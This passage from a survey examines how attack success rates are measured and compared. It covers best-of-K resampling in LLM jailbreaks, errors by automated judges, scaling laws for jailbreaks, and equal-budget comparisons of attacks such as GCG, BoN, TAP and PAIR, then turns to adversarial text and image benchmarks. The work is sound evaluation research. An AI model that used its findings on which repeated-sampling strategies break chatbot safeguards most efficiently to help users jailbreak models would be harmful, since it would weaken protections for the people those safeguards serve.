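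1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

If all requests were equally hard, a chance of only 0.56 percent per response would be enough to reach 0.89.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer match, which would count GCG as successful if any one of 392 prompts, taken from its 500 intermediate prompts, worked. GCG could also draw many responses to its final prompt with little extra computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that one optimisation step can take up to about 100 times as much computation as one more response of 256 tokens (word fragments). The plan that matched the harm from standard attacks with the least computation was to optimise less and draw 100 to 200 responses. Drawing one response per prompt is therefore inefficient for an attack like GCG, as well as unfair in this comparison.

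### What resampling alone achieves

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with the same 100 requests, but drew 49 responses at every setting. On the 13B model, the single-draw success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. If GCG was tested on similar requests, its 0.31 was the higher success rate per response.

The best-of-49 success rate, by contrast, rose with temperature. At low temperatures, a request tends to succeed every time or never, so repetition adds little. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance per draw makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. Higher temperatures therefore helped mainly by making repetition more effective, though this was less true of the smaller 7B model, whose single-draw rate also rose noticeably.

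The same mismatch can make a jailbreak look better than it is. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues tried each method about 50 times per request but sent each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak had 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 0.83. Many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on that model.

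The two studies used different judges, so we can't conclude that the best jailbreak adds only five points. The requests also make high success rates easy to reach. Some ask, for example, for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. But mild requests raise the success rates of both the jailbreak and the baseline, so they don't explain why resampling came so close.

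A later experiment used stricter requests and an ordinary temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They applied three judges:

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 0% | 100% |
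| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 0% | 50% |

Under the third judge, none of the eight jailbreaks in the main test succeeded on more than 30 percent of requests against this model. Resampling looks stronger than all of them, but this time the unequal number of attempts favors resampling, since the jailbreaks had only between 1 and 25 responses per request.

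The zeros in the table are also less reassuring than they look. If the requests were equally hard, a 0.7 percent chance per response would produce the 50 percent in the last row. A test with one response to each of 50 requests would then find no successes about 70 percent of the time.

Both teams recommend resampling as a baseline. A jailbreak with K tries should have to beat the unaltered request with K tries at the same settings. A single-try baseline is still useful because the difference between the two baselines shows how much repetition contributes on its own.

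### When the judge is wrong

The three judges' success rates for the same experiment spanned 50 points, so at least some of the judges misclassified many responses or measured something else. Nguyen and colleagues read the responses themselves and estimated a success rate of roughly 42 percent, which they call informal. Some of the responses that passed the refusal-phrase test were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

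The effect of such errors is easy to calculate for a single response per request. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes make up a share a of the responses and failures make up 1 − a, so

expected measured rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

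Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two chatbots that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Only the error rates below fit their numbers.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

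B looks much less safe than A, although they are equally vulnerable. Using the same judge for both doesn't prevent this, nor does checking that the judge is equally accurate on both. The same problem can arise when comparing two jailbreaks on a single chatbot, because a jailbreak often changes the style of the responses as well as their content.

The error can also count against the attack. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge with the same error rates as chatbot B's overstates low success rates and understates high ones. By the formula, a true rate of 0 becomes 0.30 and a true rate of 1 becomes 0.90, and the measured rate is correct only when the true rate is 0.75. Such a judge shrinks real differences between attacks as well as creating false ones.

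If people label a sample of responses, we can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for a:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This returns 0.5 for both chatbots. The sample has to cover each combination of chatbot and jailbreak, since error rates can differ across combinations. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by TPR − FPR. The magnified error is tolerable when that difference is 0.6, but too large for the estimate to be useful when the judge is close to guessing and the difference is near zero.

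A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate far more when an attack has many tries. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags each response with a probability of 1 percent, independently. With one response per request, the measured success rate is 1 percent. With 392 responses, it is 98 percent, because a single false flag counts as a success. A high best-of-K success rate may therefore come from a weak model, a weak judge or both.

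*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with human labels. The study ran five attacks on four open models, used an automatic judge to flag harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged ones. By its counts, people considered only 1,437 of these, or 22 percent, harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing.

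These judges would do better on an ordinary mix of responses. The study labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge recognises. This also means the study can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

One of the five attacks, Best-of-N (BoN), sends many randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful.

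That correction is right for a test that stops at the first flagged response, but it underrates an attack that continues past that point. If 22 percent of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses to one request contain at least one harmful response about 92 percent of the time. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. BoN's first-place ranking was unreliable, but its true rank may not have been last.

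### Estimating the success rate for more attempts

Drawing thousands of responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers estimate the success rate at other values of K from the responses they have.

For values of K up to the number of stored responses, no model is necessary. If k of M stored responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K includes at least one success is

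1 − C(M − k, K) ÷ C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from M. With 2 successes in 100 responses, for example, ten tries would succeed 19 percent of the time.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the result is meaningful only if the responses are different attempts. An unchanged prompt at temperature zero may produce 100 copies of one response, which count as one attempt. The paper suggests reporting how many responses are distinct. In its main experiments, the typical share of distinct responses was between 97 and 100 percent.

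Putting each request's observed success rate into the best-of-K formula tends to underestimate the danger when K is larger than M, because it treats a request with no successes in 100 responses as one that can never succeed. If that request's true chance of success is 0.2 percent per response, it would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries about 86 percent of the time.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, the same model that fitted ProbAttack's image results. When K is large, the share of requests that still fail then shrinks in proportion to K^(−γ), where γ is the first parameter of the distribution. If B_n is the measured success rate with n tries, the prediction for K tries is

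B_K ≈ 1 − (1 − B_n)·(n/K)^γ

Suppose 70 percent of requests succeed within 100 tries and γ is 0.4. Increasing the number of tries tenfold multiplies the 30 percent failure rate by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so the predicted success rate with 1,000 tries is 88 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, chatbot and judge. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate for 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. In their data on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained model to write its prompts, but was ahead by the 15th try. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for ADV-LLM.

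These predictions extend the measurements by a factor of ten, and what happens well beyond that range is less clear. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that success grows slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, but that the growth becomes exponential when the attacker also uses prompt injection. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the slow growth follows a clean power law and argues that the exponential stage may only reflect the limited size of the test sets.

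That explanation is plausible because any finite list has a hardest request that can still succeed. Once K is well above the number of tries that request usually needs, the remaining failures disappear exponentially, whatever pattern a larger population would follow. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a third shape, an exponential that levels off, but it plots success against the attacker's compute rather than the number of tries.

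All of these curves show the rate at which the judge labels attacks successful. If its false positives accumulate over repeated tries, a curve that accurately predicts this rate at 1,000 tries may be predicting the judge's mistakes rather than real successes.

### Rankings at equal cost

Allowing two jailbreaks the same maximum number of responses can change which one succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the chatbot Vicuna, first at their original settings. DeepInception, which got one response per request, succeeded on 32 percent of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, and got up to 25 responses across five separate searches, succeeded on 64 percent. When each attack was limited to five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66 percent and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 percent.

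With 50 requests, both gaps are more than three standard errors, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain them. But the rewriting attack also went from five searches to one, which may have hurt it more than losing 20 responses. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the rules, but it doesn't establish that DeepInception is the better attack.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ranked 11 attacks by the number of calls to the target model, counting every response, including refusals. One comparison was between BoN and TAP, which uses a second language model to write and refine prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate with five calls per request (60.5 percent to 43.5 percent), but BoN had the higher rate with 100 (96.0 percent to 91.5 percent).

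BoN's lead at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, which is weak evidence that it is ahead. The results on other chatbots are much clearer, but they favor different attacks. With 100 calls, BoN led by 34 and 48.5 points on two open models from OpenAI, while TAP led by 30.5 points on GPT-4o. A fair ranking therefore has to state the target model as well as the budget.

Two features of the test may also have affected BoN's rates. He and colleagues used one automatic judge, and BoN often needs dozens of tries, each of which gave the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. They also ran the target models at temperature zero and didn't test plain resampling, so their results don't show how much BoN gains from altering the text compared with sending the same prompt again.

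An attack may also call models other than the target. ReNeLLM had the best average success rate in the experiment, 98.7 percent, and needed only 3.9 target calls per request. But it may use its own model to rewrite a prompt several times before it sends anything to the target. He and colleagues count those calls separately, because a limit on one kind of call doesn't limit the other.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count every arithmetic operation an attack requires, including those of any helper model and the judge. The table shows three attacks on one version of the open model Tulu 3. A TFLOP is a trillion operations.

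| Attack | Success within ten steps | Average computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which rewrites prompts with a second model | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs |
| JailBroken, which uses fixed templates | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 TFLOPs |

PAIR is the best attack for someone limited to ten steps, but JailBroken reaches 50 percent success with about half the computation. Counting operations makes sense for someone who runs an open model on their own hardware. He and colleagues point out that this measure is hard to use for a commercial chatbot, because outsiders don't know how much computation each response takes.

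Some benchmarks deliberately leave the budgets unequal. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack at the budget in its original paper to reproduce the published method, and plots success against the average number of tokens used. The plot shows readers when a high success rate came with heavy token use, but not how the attack would have done with fewer tokens.

### Attackers who try again

The best-of-K success rate is still a reasonable measure. Feng and colleagues argue that it is often the better one, because real attackers can automate thousands of tries and stop at the first success. As with image attacks, one success is enough to show that the model is vulnerable.

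Chouldechova and colleagues treat the number of tries as one of the conditions of the attack, so they consider a best-of-392 rate a valid quantity to estimate. They object to comparing two methods when one gets 392 tries and the other gets one.

Choosing K is harder because attackers differ in how many attempts they can make. Commercial services limit how many requests a user can send, and He and colleagues note that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. An attacker with a copy of an open model faces neither limits nor penalties. A best-of-1,000 rate may therefore describe the threat to an open model well but greatly exaggerate it for the same model behind a monitored service.

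A large K can also hide differences in safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first try and one that complies on the tenth. Both have a success rate of 100 percent with ten tries, although the second takes ten times as many tries to break.

The best-of-K success rate assumes that the attacker can pick out a successful response as well as the judge can. This is mostly not a problem for image attacks, because an attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can check the label to see whether the attack worked. With a chatbot, an attacker who draws 1,000 responses has to find the useful one. Someone who asked for a computer program can run it, but someone who asked for technical instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. The assumption is least likely to hold for people with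 little expertise.

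## Differences in rules, inputs and components between benchmarks

The success rates of two attacks may not be comparable even when both attacks get equal tuning and the same number of tries. One attack may be allowed to change each input more freely, or may be tested on models that are easier to fool. The gap between their success rates then reflects the test set-ups as well as the attacks.

### Looser constraints on text

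An attack on a text classifier needs a search method, which proposes changes, and constraints, which reject changes that alter the text too much. New attacks often change both. If such an attack succeeds more often than an older one, its search may be better or its constraints may be looser, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) separated the effect of the search method from that of the similarity threshold for two attacks that swap words for synonyms. TextFooler uses a greedy search that replaces the most influential words first, while GeneticAttack evolves a pool of altered texts over many rounds. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. But TextFooler also accepted synonyms with a cosine similarity to the original word of at least 0.5, while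 GeneticAttack required 0.75.

Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under two sets of constraints, TextFooler's own and TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and used a grammar checker to reject new errors. They had used human raters to choose those thresholds, so that people would generally agree the meaning was unchanged. They tested each combination on 1,000 examples against BERT, a language model trained here to label film reviews as positive or negative.

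| Constraints | Greedy search (TextFooler) | Genetic search (GeneticAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Switching the search method changes the success rate by at most 3.9 points, while switching the constraints changes it by more than 80. The greedy search has the lower success rate in both rows, so it can't explain TextFooler's higher published rate. Morris and colleagues attribute the higher rate to looser constraints, but they inferred this by elimination and didn't run either search under GeneticAttack's own constraints. The original papers also attacked different sets of models and datasets, which may account for part of the gap.

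There is weaker evidence that the genetic search is better. Its lead is more than three standard errors under the loose constraints but only about one under the strict ones. It also made 42 times as many model calls as the greedy search under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones, so the attack budgets were far from equal. The paper gives TextFooler's success rate on the same dataset as 91.1 percent in one place and 86.6 percent in another, without explaining the difference.

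When an attack's constraints are loose, a model's correct answer can count as a mistake, as in Morris's example of the two bearded men. TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier reasonably called the result negative. People rated whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, giving TextFooler's reviews an average of 3.37 out of 5 and the TFAdjusted version's 4.18.

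Most of the drop in success comes from the threshold on word similarity. Without it, the strict version of TextFooler succeeds on 52.9 percent of reviews instead of 10.6 percent. Removing only the grammar check raises the rate to 11.6 percent. A paper could therefore gain tens of percentage points by relaxing one threshold, which readers may not notice. Morris and colleagues propose changing one part at a time, so that a new search method first runs under the old constraints.

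### Three conditions for success

Papers on black-box attacks also differ in what an adversarial image must achieve to count as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun describe each paper's definition with three values, each of which is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it doesn't:

- w_c: the model must give a wrong answer, or the chosen wrong answer in a targeted attack.
- w_q: the attack must finish within a fixed number of queries to the model.
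- w_ε: the altered image must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

Their example is a pair of untargeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The published success rates are 92.2 percent for the Square attack and 100 percent for ZO-ADMM (98 in the review's own table of results). Square's definition of success is [1, 0, 1], with a maximum L2 distance of 5. ZO-ADMM's is [1, 0, 0], so any misclassified image counts, however much the attack changed it. A fair comparison would count only the ZO-ADMM images within a distance of 5, and the published rate doesn't show how many there are.

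Of the 20 attacks in the review, nine use Square's definition, six use ZO-ADMM's and only two apply all three conditions. For qFool and GeoDA, even w_c is 0. The qFool and GeoDA papers fix the number of queries and report the median distance from the original image, which doesn't show what share of the images fooled the model.

A fair comparison requires a matching definition, but readers also have to check the distance measure, its limit and the model. P-RGF, another score-based attack, has the same three values as Square and a higher success rate on Inception v3 under an L2 limit, at 98.1 percent. But its limit was about 16.4, more than three times Square's. When both attacks used an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on that network, Square succeeded 99.7 percent of the time and P-RGF 97.3 percent.

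### Giving the older attack the same resources

The three values also leave out the attacker's resources. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much of the target's output it sees, and what data and pretrained models it has. They found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that had fewer of these resources.

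For example, ODS-RGF queries the target model but uses four surrogate models to choose its changes. In its original evaluation, it needed about half as many queries as Square, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same surrogates by running a transfer attack first, then using Square only on the images that hadn't fooled the target. This simple combination succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries. ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and failed on 2.3 percent of images, while Square alone averaged 2,317 queries. The surrogates were valuable, but ODS-RGF used them much less effectively than the simple combination did.

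The comparison should also include attacks that need less information. Suya and colleagues studied targets that return only the top class and a confidence score. Their adaptation of Square beat the best published attack for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the class, beat the adapted Square at most query limits. Beating other attacks designed for a setting is therefore weak evidence that an attack makes good use of the information available there.

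### The optimiser behind a transfer attack

Transfer attacks also combine several parts. The surrogate supplies gradients, and a base optimiser uses them to change the image step by step. Researchers who develop a better way to calculate the gradients may test it only with the simplest optimiser, the basic iterative method. If a better optimiser would have given the same improvement, the new calculation adds little for an attacker who already uses that optimiser.

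*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, which runs more than 30 transfer attacks under common rules. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. In the main test, each of ten models serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. The strongest optimiser Li and colleagues found adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and carries momentum over from earlier steps.

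The table shows average transfer success over all ten surrogates. Li and colleagues report the targets' accuracy instead. Because every model classified the original photographs correctly, transfer success is 100 percent minus accuracy.

| Method added to the optimiser | Basic optimiser | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 57.6% |
| NAA | 27.4% | 57.4% |
| ILA++ | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| FIA | 19.9% | 45.9% |
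| TAP | 8.8% | 48.5% |

NAA adds 19 points with the basic optimiser, the most of the four methods, but its advantage disappears with the stronger one. The same change takes FIA from 11.5 points better than no added method to 11.7 points worse. All four methods use the surrogate's intermediate layers to guide the attack, because features in those layers tend to be more similar across models than the final outputs are. The stronger optimiser probably provides much of the same benefit by preventing the attack from relying on details of one surrogate.

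Testing a method only with a weak optimiser can also hide an improvement. SE is a method for vision transformers, which are newer image models than the convolutional networks that most transfer papers attack. On the transformer DeiT-B, SE raised transfer success by 1.1 points with the basic optimiser and by 18.0 points with the stronger one.

The ranking of methods that retrain the surrogate also changed with the optimiser. RFA trains the surrogate on adversarial images, while MoreBayesian fine-tunes it to represent a range of similar models. RFA led MoreBayesian by 15.9 points with the basic optimiser but trailed it by 15.9 with the stronger one. Li and colleagues invented MoreBayesian, so their result needs independent support. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* provides some, ranking MoreBayesian first among eight attacks that draw on several surrogates.

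Three other methods in TA-Bench (VT, IR and TAIG) average several gradients at each step, each calculated on a randomly altered copy of the image. VT calculates 20 per step. Li and colleagues compared each method with a plain attack that made the same kind of alterations and calculated the same number of gradients. The plain attack had higher average transfer success in all three cases. The extra gradients may therefore explain most of the gains that the original papers attributed to more elaborate ideas.

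### The surrogate and the targets

Even with the same optimiser, changing the surrogate can change which attack has the higher success rate. With the basic optimiser and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA had slightly higher transfer success than NAA, 31.5 to 29.7 percent. With ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, NAA was far ahead, 36.1 to 19.7 percent. Older papers often use ResNet-50, so a method that suits it has an advantage in comparisons with their results.

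The choice of target models can have a larger effect. GAPF is an attack that trains a neural network to produce adversarial images directly. Li and colleagues compared it with their stronger optimiser, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate for both. GAPF had a slightly higher success rate on VGG-19, an old convolutional network (93.8 percent against 92.9), but a much lower one on the transformer ViT-B (14.2 percent against 50.5). Someone who tested both attacks only on VGG-19 could have concluded that GAPF was better.

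Li and colleagues tuned every method on 500 separate photographs, but they used the benchmark's own models to choose the settings, which may suit those models better than others. They therefore repeated the test on 15 further models. The conclusions stayed the same, except that a different method had the highest average.

Three smaller details can also affect transfer success:

- *Model weights.* The software library torchvision has updated its ResNet models with stronger training, which makes them harder to fool. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked different models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends the updated versions.
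- *Preparation of the image.* A classifier in use normally resizes and crops each picture first, but many papers on transfer attacks skip this step. In TA-Bench, including it lowered the basic attack's transfer success from 13.8 to 12.2 percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.
- *File format.* Attacks calculate fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. The 2026 review recommends saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it. These formats are not equivalent, because PNG keeps every pixel value while JPG discards fine detail. Some researchers use JPG compression as a defence for that reason, so a benchmark should specify one format.

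### More than 100 attacks under common rules

The same review, from February 2026, tested more than 100 transfer attacks on eight ordinary models and five defences. Most attacks used ResNet-50, one of the eight models, as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps and targeted ones for 300.

Many newer attacks were no better than older ones. Among methods that change how the attack calculates or uses gradients, VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7 percent. Of the 21 such methods that the review lists after it, ten did worse, including AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9 percent and AI-FGTM at 36.3 percent. The best, MEF, reached 77.5 percent. The review takes these results as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

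Some of VMI-FGSM's lead probably comes from extra computation. It uses the VT method, which calculates many gradients per step, while AI-FGTM calculates one, so giving every attack ten steps doesn't equalize the computation. MI-FGSM, an older method that also calculates one gradient per step, is a better comparison for AI-FGTM. It averaged 38.3 percent, so AI-FGTM is still behind, but by 2 points instead of 16. It is hard to tell how many of the ten methods failed to improve on their predecessors without knowing how much computation each attack uses.

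Papers also compare methods that can be used together. An attacker can transform the image before each step and also use a better way of calculating gradients, but some papers show that a new transformation works by comparing it with older gradient methods. Transformations tend to do better in general, so this test is easy to pass. The best transformation in the benchmark, OPS, averaged 91.2 percent. The review recommends comparing a method with others of its own type, then testing whether it adds anything when combined with other types.

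### Images that a model already gets wrong

A benchmark with many target models also has to decide which images to score, since images that a model misclassified before the attack can count as successes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* defines success as the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies, and the results suggest that errors from before the attack inflate some of its success rates.

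One defended model, trained on adversarial images, misclassified 39.7 percent of the images from the basic iterative method, which fooled the undefended ViT only 7.5 percent of the time. The defended model probably gets almost 40 percent of the unaltered photographs wrong, since it seems unlikely that the defence made it five times easier to fool. In the targeted tests, where an ordinary mistake rarely counts as a success, nearly all attacks succeeded against it 0.2 percent of the time or less.

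Such errors make attacks look more alike than they are. Suppose the defended model misclassifies 39 percent of the original photographs and those stay wrong after the attack. Leaving them out, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation, gives much lower rates:

| Attack | Reported success | Success on images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 2.6% |
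| MEF | 47.6% | 14.1% |

MEF's reported rate is only 1.2 times MI-FGSM's, but on this assumption MEF caused errors on more than five times as many of the images that the model originally classified correctly.

The usual remedy, which TA-Bench follows, is to score attacks only on images that all the models classify correctly before the attack. Every model is then tested on the same images, but the rule favors easy ones. If ten models were each right on 80 percent of images and made their mistakes independently, all ten would be right on only 11 percent. Real models share many of their mistakes, so more images remain, but these still tend to be clear pictures that are probably harder to attack. The selection also depends on which models are in the benchmark, so two benchmarks that follow this rule can report different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

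### Large perturbations and easy aims

The most common test of transfer attacks is untargeted, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that this test is too lenient to show whether defences share weaknesses. A large perturbation can fool several models just by degrading the image, especially when any wrong answer counts.

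They ran seven attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on 500 images that all the models classified correctly. The table gives average transfer success on three other undefended models for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

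OPS ranks first in every test, while MEF and BFA are always close and swap places between tests. The choice of test therefore affects this ranking less than it affects how dangerous transfer attacks appear.

The falling rates don't prove that distortion caused the earlier successes, because a smaller limit weakens any attack, including one that exploits a real shared weakness. PGD also had a limit of 16/255 but fooled the other models only 6.2 percent of the time, so a perturbation of that size doesn't ruin most images by itself, and its pattern must matter too. A simple test with random noise at both limits would measure how much damage distortion does on its own.

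The targeted test may also be stricter than intended. Wang and colleagues list ten steps for attacks on classifiers, whereas the February 2026 benchmark allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks. AWT, one of the seven attacks, reached the target class on its own surrogate in only 13.6 percent of attempts. Its targeted transfer success of 0.0 percent may therefore be because the attack hadn't finished rather than because it transfers badly.

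### Credit given to similar architecture

Researchers often attribute high transfer success to similar architecture, meaning that the surrogate and the target have the same kind of layers and connections. Wang and colleagues tested this with two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 6.4 percent of the time when transferred from one version to the other.

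Part of the reason is that the adversarially trained version is hard to fool. Even a white-box PGD attack on it succeeded only 32.2 percent of the time. To adjust for this, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing transfer success by white-box success on the same target. For PGD images built on the ordinary version, that gives 0.4 ÷ 32.2, or about 1 percent, so transfer is weak even after the correction.

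Models with similar training can share more weaknesses than models with the same architecture. PGD images built on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled an adversarially trained ViT-B, a different kind of transformer, 13.6 percent of the time. Those built on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6 percent of the time.

The surrogate's training can also change which attack looks stronger. With a limit of 16/255 and the adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, PGD reached an average transfer success of 78.5 percent on ordinary models, compared with 71.9 percent for OPS with an ordinary ResNet-50. A paper that introduced PGD together with this surrogate could have presented PGD as the better attack, even though OPS also improved with a different surrogate, reaching 95.5 percent with ConvNeXt-B.

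Wang and colleagues propose four controls:

1. Use a limit of 4/255 for the main untargeted test, to reduce errors caused by distortion.
2. Add a targeted test at 16/255, where a random mistake rarely counts as a success.
3. Test transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models with the same architecture, to separate the effects of architecture and training.
4. Score only images that all the models get right before the attack.

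These controls don't guarantee that a ranking will hold for other models. At 4/255, OPS had five times PGD's transfer success on ordinary classifiers. On four adversarially trained classifiers, OPS averaged 5.9 percent and PGD averaged 5.8 percent.

### Attacks designed for other settings

An objection to common rules is that they penalise attacks with a different purpose. RFCoA, for example, is mainly meant for the physical world, where adversarial images have to survive changing conditions. In the February 2026 benchmark, it averaged 24.8 percent on targeted attacks with digital images, compared with 42.2 percent for SASD-WS. DiffAttack gives up some transfer success to make its changes harder to see, but this earns it no credit in the benchmark. These low rates don't show that either attack is bad at its intended task.

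Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the right constraints on text depend on the situation. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, but someone distributing an illegal document may not care whether readers notice the alterations, because the readers want the document anyway. The TFAdjusted grammar check would reject texts that are good enough for the distributor.

A fixed number of steps puts attacks with fast steps at a disadvantage. In tests by Suya and colleagues, a targeted attack called MIDI-FGSM had a success rate below 20 percent after the usual 40 steps. With more steps, the rate rose to nearly 80 percent, in less time than the slower Admix-FGSM needed for 40 steps. But another attack's success rate against an adversarially trained model peaked after about ten steps, so no single number of steps suits every attack and target.

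The objection is a good reason to test an attack under the conditions it was designed for as well as under standard ones, but it doesn't justify comparing the attack's published success rate with rates from other set-ups. If RFCoA's advantage is that its images still work in the physical world, a fair test would put the rival attacks' images through the same physical conditions.

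## Equal budgets and full curves as comparison protocols

Two attacks matched at one success rate may rank differently at another, and a shared perturbation limit does not equalise computing time. Some protocols therefore give every attack the same budget and compare whole curves instead of single points.

The most detailed example is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025), a benchmark for white-box attacks on image classifiers. Papers usually score fixed-budget attacks such as PGD by their success rate at one perturbation limit ε, and minimum-norm attacks such as FMN by the median size of the perturbations they find. For both kinds of attack, AttackBench records the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model on each image.

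### How AttackBench runs an attack

The benchmark has five stages:

1. Choose a varied set of target models. The published test used five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, most of them with defences.
2. Run each attack on each model with at most 2,000 model calls per image, and record the smallest successful perturbation.
3. Score the attack on each model by how close it comes to the best result that any attack achieved.
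4. Average the scores over the models.
5. Rank the attacks separately for each distance measure.

A forward call returns the model's outputs and a backward call returns a gradient. An ordinary attack step uses one of each, so the cap allows 1,000 steps. Because the cap counts calls rather than steps, it also covers restarts and any search for good settings during the run.

In the extended version of *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) enforce the cap without editing the attacks' code by wrapping the model in a program that counts the calls for each image. After call 2,000, the program returns the correct class and a gradient of zero whatever the attack submits, so the attack keeps running but can't improve. The program also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better.

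Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the perturbation, so they need an extra search to find a small one. Under an L-infinity limit, the search starts at ε = 1/255, doubles ε after each failure and halves it after each success. Once it has one limit that fails and one that works, it tries values in between. The search splits the 2,000 calls across ten rounds, so PGD gets about 100 steps at each limit, while a minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 steps in a single search. Some fixed-budget attacks still rank near the top despite having fewer steps at each limit.

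The budget cap doesn't cover tuning. Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every implementation at its default settings, so a low score may be due to a weak attack or poor defaults.

### The optimality score

An attack's success rate at a limit ε is the share of images with a recorded distance of at most ε. AttackBench plots the reverse, the model's remaining accuracy as ε grows, so a stronger attack has a lower curve. It also builds a curve for an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. The score, called optimality, compares the areas under the two curves:

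optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) ÷ (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

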